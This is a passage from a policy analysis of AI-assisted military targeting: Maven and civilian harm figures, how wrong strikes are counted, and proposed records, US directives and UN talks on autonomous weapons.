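Looking at other wars doesn't solve the problem, because the relaxed rules and Maven spread through the same wars at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2025) reports that civilian casualty counts rose across American war zones, including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, after Trump relaxed the rules, which fits the view that the rules were to blame. But Maven also reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017. By the end of 2018 the military was using it at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

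It is also unclear when Maven began to affect operations in Somalia. Special operators there at first found it useless and disconnected it. Manson, quoted by Kraus, writes that "it may as well have been in a closet". They later found it useful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The "after" period therefore includes an unknown number of strikes in which the software played no part.

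Shabibi is right that there is no evidence here that Maven reduced harm to civilians. There is also no good evidence that it increased harm, though readers may infer from the headline that it did. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

### What a detection can add

A 2019 strike in Syria suggests one way accurate software could lead to more wrong strikes. During the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim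 of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and without that detection the men might have driven home unnoticed. In the model, software like this increases the number of nominations, but it reduces the share that are wrong only if it also helps somebody find out who is inside the vehicle.

Detection can also save people. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. This is possible, because the strike team overlooked a child on the video. But a program that spots people and vehicles would not have shown the team that the people on screen were an aid group's staff at work.

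### Whose count to use

Anyone measuring wrong strikes has to choose between official figures and those of outside groups, and in Somalia the result depends on that choice. The Pentagon told Congress that its operations there killed or injured no civilians in 2017. In early 2020, AFRICOM acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

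The two civilian deaths AFRICOM acknowledged were a woman and a child, killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. The command first announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and corrected this a year later (The Intercept, 2019). An evaluator using official figures in 2018 would have recorded the strike as a success.

The gap between independent and official counts of civilian deaths has remained wide. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US government has confirmed five. Including the reports that Airwars considers weaker brings the number of alleged deaths to between 244 and 407.

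Outside counts also have problems. Al-Shabaab bans smartphones with cameras in its territory and punishes suspected spies. Amnesty International's researchers could not visit the sites they investigated, and they discarded the testimony of many people they determined had lied. Sources may also disagree about who was a civilian. Airwars lists an October 2022 strike as killing "0 – 1" civilians because local reports conflicted about whether one of the dead was a militant. A minimum count like the one in the Maven comparison would record zero civilian deaths for this strike.

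These weaknesses matter less if they stay the same over time, since a count that always misses half of the deaths can still reveal a trend. But changes in reporting can make the trend misleading. If journalists and aid groups began to watch Somalia more closely after the surge in strikes, the share of strikes known to have harmed civilians could rise even if the real share did not.

Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of wrong strikes. Of the five incidents Amnesty International investigated, two killed civilians near a vehicle carrying suspected fighters. In others, the attackers appear to have mistaken civilians for fighters. One of these strikes, in November 2017, killed three farmers camped by a road after irrigating their land late into the night. A total that combines both kinds of death could hide a large fall in one of them.

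Even the number of strikes depends on who counts them. Amnesty International's figure for 2018 and the official one for 2019 add up to 110, compared with 153 in Airwars' data for nearly the same two years. Airwars includes alleged strikes, and AFRICOM confirmed some of its strikes only when somebody asked. The number also depends on what counts as a strike. On one night in February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, which could count as one operation or as more than 85 strikes. If two civilians died, the rate would be two deaths per operation or about 0.02 per strike, so a comparison is meaningful only if it uses the same unit throughout.

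Official figures have become less useful since then. DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that AFRICOM had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia this year by 3 December, but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The government can also take a long time to accept deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official report on 2025 strikes in Yemen that became public only this August. A drop in officially confirmed deaths could therefore mean fewer wrong strikes, slower investigations or less reporting.

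### Can the Pentagon tell which strikes used AI?

One of the strikes in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq who was standing a few metres from a parked car. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

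When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

Those answers are hard to reconcile. If nobody can match the strike to Moore's list, an investigation that found no sign of AI may have had no record to check. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments, and none examined the technology used to choose the target. According to Shabibi, the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven has assisted remains classified. It is unclear whether the military has ever counted them.

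Recording AI use seems technically feasible. Whitworth said last year that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If the label stayed with the product when an analyst copied it into a target folder, an investigator could later see which parts of the folder came from software. The label would not show every influence AI had, since an analyst might look at a building only because a program had ranked it highly.

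Congress doesn't have this information either. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked "that kind of fidelity" on whether a person always helps to approve strikes. Ansari (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the Pentagon report on the AI it used in Iran, including its accuracy, false positives and false negatives. The Pentagon could hardly calculate an error rate without better records of which strikes the software had influenced, though it could describe the software without them.

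### What a force would have to record

Each unknown in the model needs a record for every nominated target, including those that nobody attacked:

| Record | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| **AI use:** which program and version, and whether it found, ranked or described the target | Whether AI-assisted nominations are wrong more or less often than others |
| **Age of data:** the date of each source, and when somebody last checked what the target was used for | How quickly the risk of error grows as information gets older |
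| **Review time:** how long the reviewer spent and which sources the reviewer opened | Whether hurried reviews miss more errors |
| **Overrides:** when a person rejected the software's answer or went ahead despite a warning | How often human judgment improves the result or makes it worse |
| **Near misses:** targets dropped or attacks aborted because of an error, and who or what found it | How many errors each check catches |
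| **Outcome:** what the target turned out to be, preferably from a source outside the attacking unit | How many errors got through |

Near misses may be the most useful of these records because they are more common than wrong strikes. With both checks in place, the model's first 1,000 nominations produce six wrong strikes and 24 errors caught in time. The force could learn from all 30 errors and would see which check caught each of the 24. The American records from Afghanistan mostly left out near misses.

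A low number of overrides could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Kraus describes an officer who agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." To tell these cases apart, a force has to know whether the accepted conclusions were right. It also has to look at rejected targets, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error but also reject every valid target.

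The date of the last review can mislead in the same way. The military had repeatedly revalidated the school in Minab as a target, so its record could have looked recent. A useful entry would list the picture the reviewer examined, the picture's date and the question the reviewer was trying to answer.

A force can find some errors without waiting for a wrong strike. Before a campaign, it could pick 300 approved targets at random and have a separate team investigate each one thoroughly. If the team found no errors, the force could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approved targets were wrong. A list of 5,000 could still contain almost 50 wrong targets, so a clean audit would rule out widespread errors but not a wrong strike like the one at Minab.

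A force could measure the effect of the software itself by introducing it in stages. It might choose half of its targeting teams by lot to receive a new system first, keep the same rules of engagement for all teams, and compare the two groups' errors after six months. This would avoid the main weakness of the Somalia comparison, in which the rules and the software changed within the same year. It would also address a difficulty with CNA's proposal that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong targets. A force may use the two kinds of weapon in very different places, which would make their error rates hard to compare.

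Some of this would cost very little, since targeting software can automatically record when a user opens a file and approves a target. Measuring outcomes costs more because people have to investigate them, and the Pentagon has been cutting that work. Crow and Warren (2026) cite a May report by the Pentagon's inspector general that the Army had halted funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and that staff who specialised in preventing and responding to such harm had left their posts. A lawmaker's letter published by Capitol Releases refers to reports that Central Command's team for tracking civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one. At a rate of one target a day, that person would need more than 35 years to investigate the 13,000 targets struck in Iran.

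## Writing both safeguards into policy and international rules

Armed forces can choose whether to keep most of the records needed to measure their mistakes. A government can require these records, along with human review and up-to-date target files. The main American rule on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers human judgment in some detail but contains little about the information used to identify a target. International talks on autonomous weapons have had a similar emphasis.

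### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive mainly requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is looser than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A weapon may choose its own targets if people exercised appropriate judgment when they designed and released it.

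The Department of Defense adds more specific requirements:

- *Testing.* Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.
- *Limits.* A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator.
- *Displays.* Trained operators must be able to tell what the system is doing and which actions it will take by itself. A display like this might have helped the Patriot operator who didn't realise that "ready" meant "fire".
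- *Monitoring.* Once a weapon that needed senior approval is in service, somebody must watch for changes in its surroundings, its data inputs or its use that could make it fail.

Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". The review does not apply to weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator, or to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

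CSIS called the review "incredibly rigorous", but outsiders can't confirm this. Officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit the waivers. It also noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has taken part in American drone strikes.

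### Software that isn't a weapon

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out most decision-support software, including Maven. Whether the directive applies depends on where the software is installed. It covers a program on a drone that points out possible targets to the operator, because the program is part of a weapon. It probably doesn't cover the same program when it runs at a headquarters and adds targets to a list, even though the list may lead to far more strikes.

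The Minab strike could therefore have complied fully with the directive. People had chosen the target, so the missiles would not have needed the senior review. Even if they had needed it, the reviewers would have studied the missile and its operators rather than the Defense Intelligence Agency's record of a building in Iran.

Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should address this gap when it next updates the directive, because the war in Iran had shown AI being used before and after anyone fires a weapon. The company Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. It isn't clear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

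### The revision ordered in June

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

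Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he and Nguyen welcome the memorandum's emphasis on a human chain of command but doubt that people will trust this White House to carry it out. The part of the memorandum on accountability makes commanders answerable for obligations about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but doesn't mention strikes on the wrong target.

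Two other orders in the memorandum could improve information more directly. One requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up shared exchanges for AI data and models, and the other requires them to standardise how they test AI. A shared exchange might have carried the 2019 note about the school to the people who needed it, but only if the exchange included ordinary target records as well as data for training software.

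For a time, a private contract contained a stricter limit than the directive. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. The memorandum now tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on national security AI. Contract terms are a weak way to set them, since a government can usually find another supplier. The limit on weapons also would not have protected the school, because Claude was used in software that helped people choose targets.

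### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal so far is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. The draft would turn the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

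The committee also tries to explain what the standard means in practice. Operators would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository.

Those last two requirements would supply some of the records whose absence made the Somalia comparison so hard to interpret. An investigator could find out what the software had displayed about a building and whether it had made similar errors elsewhere. Their usefulness would depend heavily on which systems the final law covers, since a log kept only for weapons would not have included Maven's recommendation.

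The draft does less to protect the quality of target records. An operator could have perfect monitoring data about a missile but only a ten-year-old file on the building it is flying towards. None of the provisions the Arms Control Association lists would set an age limit for intelligence or require a second source. The testing office that would enforce the standards also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

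Similarly, the committee's draft would ban using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target them. Congress would learn more about how often the software is wrong from Representative Ansari's proposed report on AI in the Iran war than from a rule about the moment of launch, but the report would come only after the strikes.

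### The civilian harm plan of 2022

The American military has tried once to make better information a routine part of targeting. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon issued its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. Earlier reforms, including those in Afghanistan, had depended heavily on individual commanders. The plan was meant to give every command permanent staff and procedures.

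Much of the plan dealt with information. New teams would help commanders understand how civilians lived in an area and what they depended on, such as water and power. Targeting staff would guard against misidentification, partly by countering bias in how people interpret evidence. A shared data system would hold reports of civilian harm, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect and share lessons. In December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of the plan into a standing instruction.

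The Pentagon began to dismantle the work in 2025. Losses since then include specialist staff, funding for the Army's data platform and most of Central Command's team for tracking civilian casualties. Congress had written the centre into law in December 2022, so officials could not simply abolish it, but the legal requirement achieves little if the centre has hardly any staff.

The plan lasted less than three years, too short a time to judge how many wrong strikes it prevented. But its end suggests that the loss of information quality is harder to notice than the loss of human control. If a commander removed the last person who approves strikes, everyone in the headquarters would notice that day, whereas the loss of an analyst who updates maps of clinics may go unnoticed until a missile hits a clinic.

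The main replacement in the Middle East is narrower. After Minab, Central Command strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets and helped add automatic checks to Maven. These changes address the immediate fault, but they are one command's procedures, and a later commander could relax them without asking Congress. They also can't replace the specialists who knew how to find out what a building was used for.

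### How the UN talks treated the two safeguards

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since agreeing on a mandate in 2013. Campaigners wanted them to adopt "meaningful human control" as the standard, and the early debate was largely about what the term meant and whether new law should require it.

The United States made a different case in 2018. *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* described how technology might reduce harm to civilians. Software could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians or improve their estimates of a strike's effects, and more accurate weapons could identify targets automatically. Some munitions could disable themselves, and machines could reduce the need to fire quickly in self-defence. A second American paper, in 2019, set out how existing law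 applies to autonomous functions.

The 2018 paper made much the same argument for information as CNA's study from that year, but it described possible benefits without requiring states to achieve them. A state could agree with every example and still buy software that finds more targets while improving none of its files. Other delegations also had reason to be suspicious, since the paper supported the American view that new rules were unnecessary.

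The principles that states endorsed in 2019 focused more on human control than on information quality. They required humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In 2023 the group of government experts working on the subject added that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its use, and should train its operators.

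By 2025 the group's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American preference for "appropriate" judgment with the campaigners' word "control". The draft dealt with information mainly by requiring that users be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. That requirement would cover a drone that attacks tractors for reasons nobody understands, but it would do much less about a fully predictable missile aimed at the wrong building. The talks also leave out most decision-support software because they are about autonomous weapons.

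The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a separate American initiative from 2023 that dozens of states have endorsed, applies more broadly, to military AI in general. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias, but the declaration is not legally binding.

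### Who wants which rules

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would also limit where, when and against what a force could use other autonomous weapons, and require that people be able to supervise them and step in. The ICRC repeated its call for action in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during November's conference in Geneva, and asked states to preserve meaningful human control.

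The ICRC proposes limits on autonomous weapons mainly because the person who activates one does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, which is partly a problem of information. One proposed limit would therefore let these weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not objects that are military because of their current use, such as houses that soldiers have occupied. This would keep the weapons away from the targets on which information goes out of date fastest.

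States that want a treaty argue that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges and that existing law is not enough. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, while the Guardian put the number of supporting states at more than 100.

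The United States and Russia prefer to rely on existing law. They point out that it already bans attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. The American government adds that strict new rules could block technology that would protect civilians. In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed draft articles that drew their bans and precautions from existing law.

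Existing law imposes strong duties to verify targets. Those duties applied at Minab, but the planners still relied on an outdated record. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered that strike, which is a serious limitation of the proposed treaty. Its supporters could fairly answer that they want to prevent a different kind of accident, in which no person has looked at the target.

### The decision of November 2026

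The conference ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Most states present wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but they settled for a weaker mandate to draw up an instrument by consensus. The Guardian, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, noted that the instrument "may not carry any legal obligations".

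News reports describe this outcome differently. Bot Mutiny calls it a collapse and blames Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) treats it as limited progress. It reports that experts now have two years to write the rules, and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

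Under the previous mandate, from 2023, experts only had to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Moving from elements to an instrument is modest progress. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but that deadline will now pass without one.

States that are tired of waiting could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could adopt stricter rules without the consent of Russia or the United States. The treaty would not bind those two countries, but it might still influence them through their allies and arms makers.

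### Which rules could outsiders check?

Verification is difficult for all of these proposals. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether a drone's software waits for approval. A 2021 UN report described the possible autonomous use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya. Because the drone could operate without a data link to its operator, some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this.

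| Rule | What an outsider could see | How a force could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Almost nothing | Approve a target every 20 seconds |
| A weapon attacks only certain objects, in a set area and period | Strikes outside the limits, if the limits are public | Set very wide limits |
| Intelligence must be recent | Sometimes, whether newer public images contradict the target's label | Renew the date without looking at a new picture |
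| A second source must agree | Nothing without access to the file | Count two reports from the same informant |
| Developers test the system before use | Whether they publish the results | Test it in easy conditions |
| The force investigates wrong strikes and publishes the findings | Whether a report appears, and whether it fits outside evidence | Delay the report or rely on the unit involved |

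A rule on information is easier for outsiders to check than a rule on human control. After the Minab strike, journalists used old satellite images to work out roughly when the school had been fenced off from the base, something a careful planner would have seen. No outsider could determine what the approving officer was thinking or whether that officer felt free to refuse.

Rules on information are also somewhat easier to audit than rules on human control. An inspector can check in the records which image a reviewer opened and when a satellite took it. A log can show that a reviewer spent 20 minutes on a target, but not whether the reviewer gave it any thought. Very short review times are still informative, since nobody can assess a person's role in an armed group in 20 seconds.

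Public reporting is the easiest duty to check, because anyone can see when a report is missing. It can't protect the victims of the first wrong strike, but it makes it harder for a force to pretend to follow the other rules. For example, a force that claims to use recent intelligence will struggle to explain a strike on a school that opened years earlier.

### A rule that requires both

A combined rule would need to apply to the decision to attack, whatever weapon or software the force uses. Otherwise a state could avoid it by moving the AI from the drone to the headquarters. It might require the following:

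1. *A recent look at the target.* Somebody must check what the object is used for now and record the evidence. The time limit would be short for a house and longer for a bunker.
2. *A separate source.* At least one piece of evidence must not come from the database or software that nominated the target.
3. *An informed person with power to refuse.* Whoever approves the attack must see the age of the evidence, any warnings and any disagreement between sources. An unresolved warning stops the attack until somebody resolves it.
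4. *The same checks before releasing an autonomous weapon.* The force must check the area and restrict the weapon to objects it can identify reliably there. The weapon must stop when the time limit expires.
5. *Records and outside audits.* The force keeps the evidence, lets an independent body examine a random sample and publishes what went wrong.

The first two clauses would have made a person look at a current image of the school. The third would have stopped commanders from going ahead while warnings about old intelligence were unresolved. Either safeguard could have prevented the strike, and each can catch errors the other misses, since a reviewer may misread a new image and a warning system may fail to flag an old file.

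Armed forces would need an exception for immediate self-defence, because a ship's crew can't look for a second source while a missile approaches. This exception is the rule's weakest point, since a force can interpret "immediate self-defence" as broadly as the American military did in Kabul. A narrower exception could apply only when looking for a second source would probably lead to deaths, and the commander would have to record why.

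The rule would also slow a large campaign, so states that value speed are unlikely to accept it in a treaty that needs everyone's consent. But a country can apply the rule on its own by refusing to bomb a target until its ally supplies the date of the intelligence and a second source, much as the Dutch now plan to set their own age limits. If several allies did this, the country that chooses the targets would have to keep such records for every joint mission.
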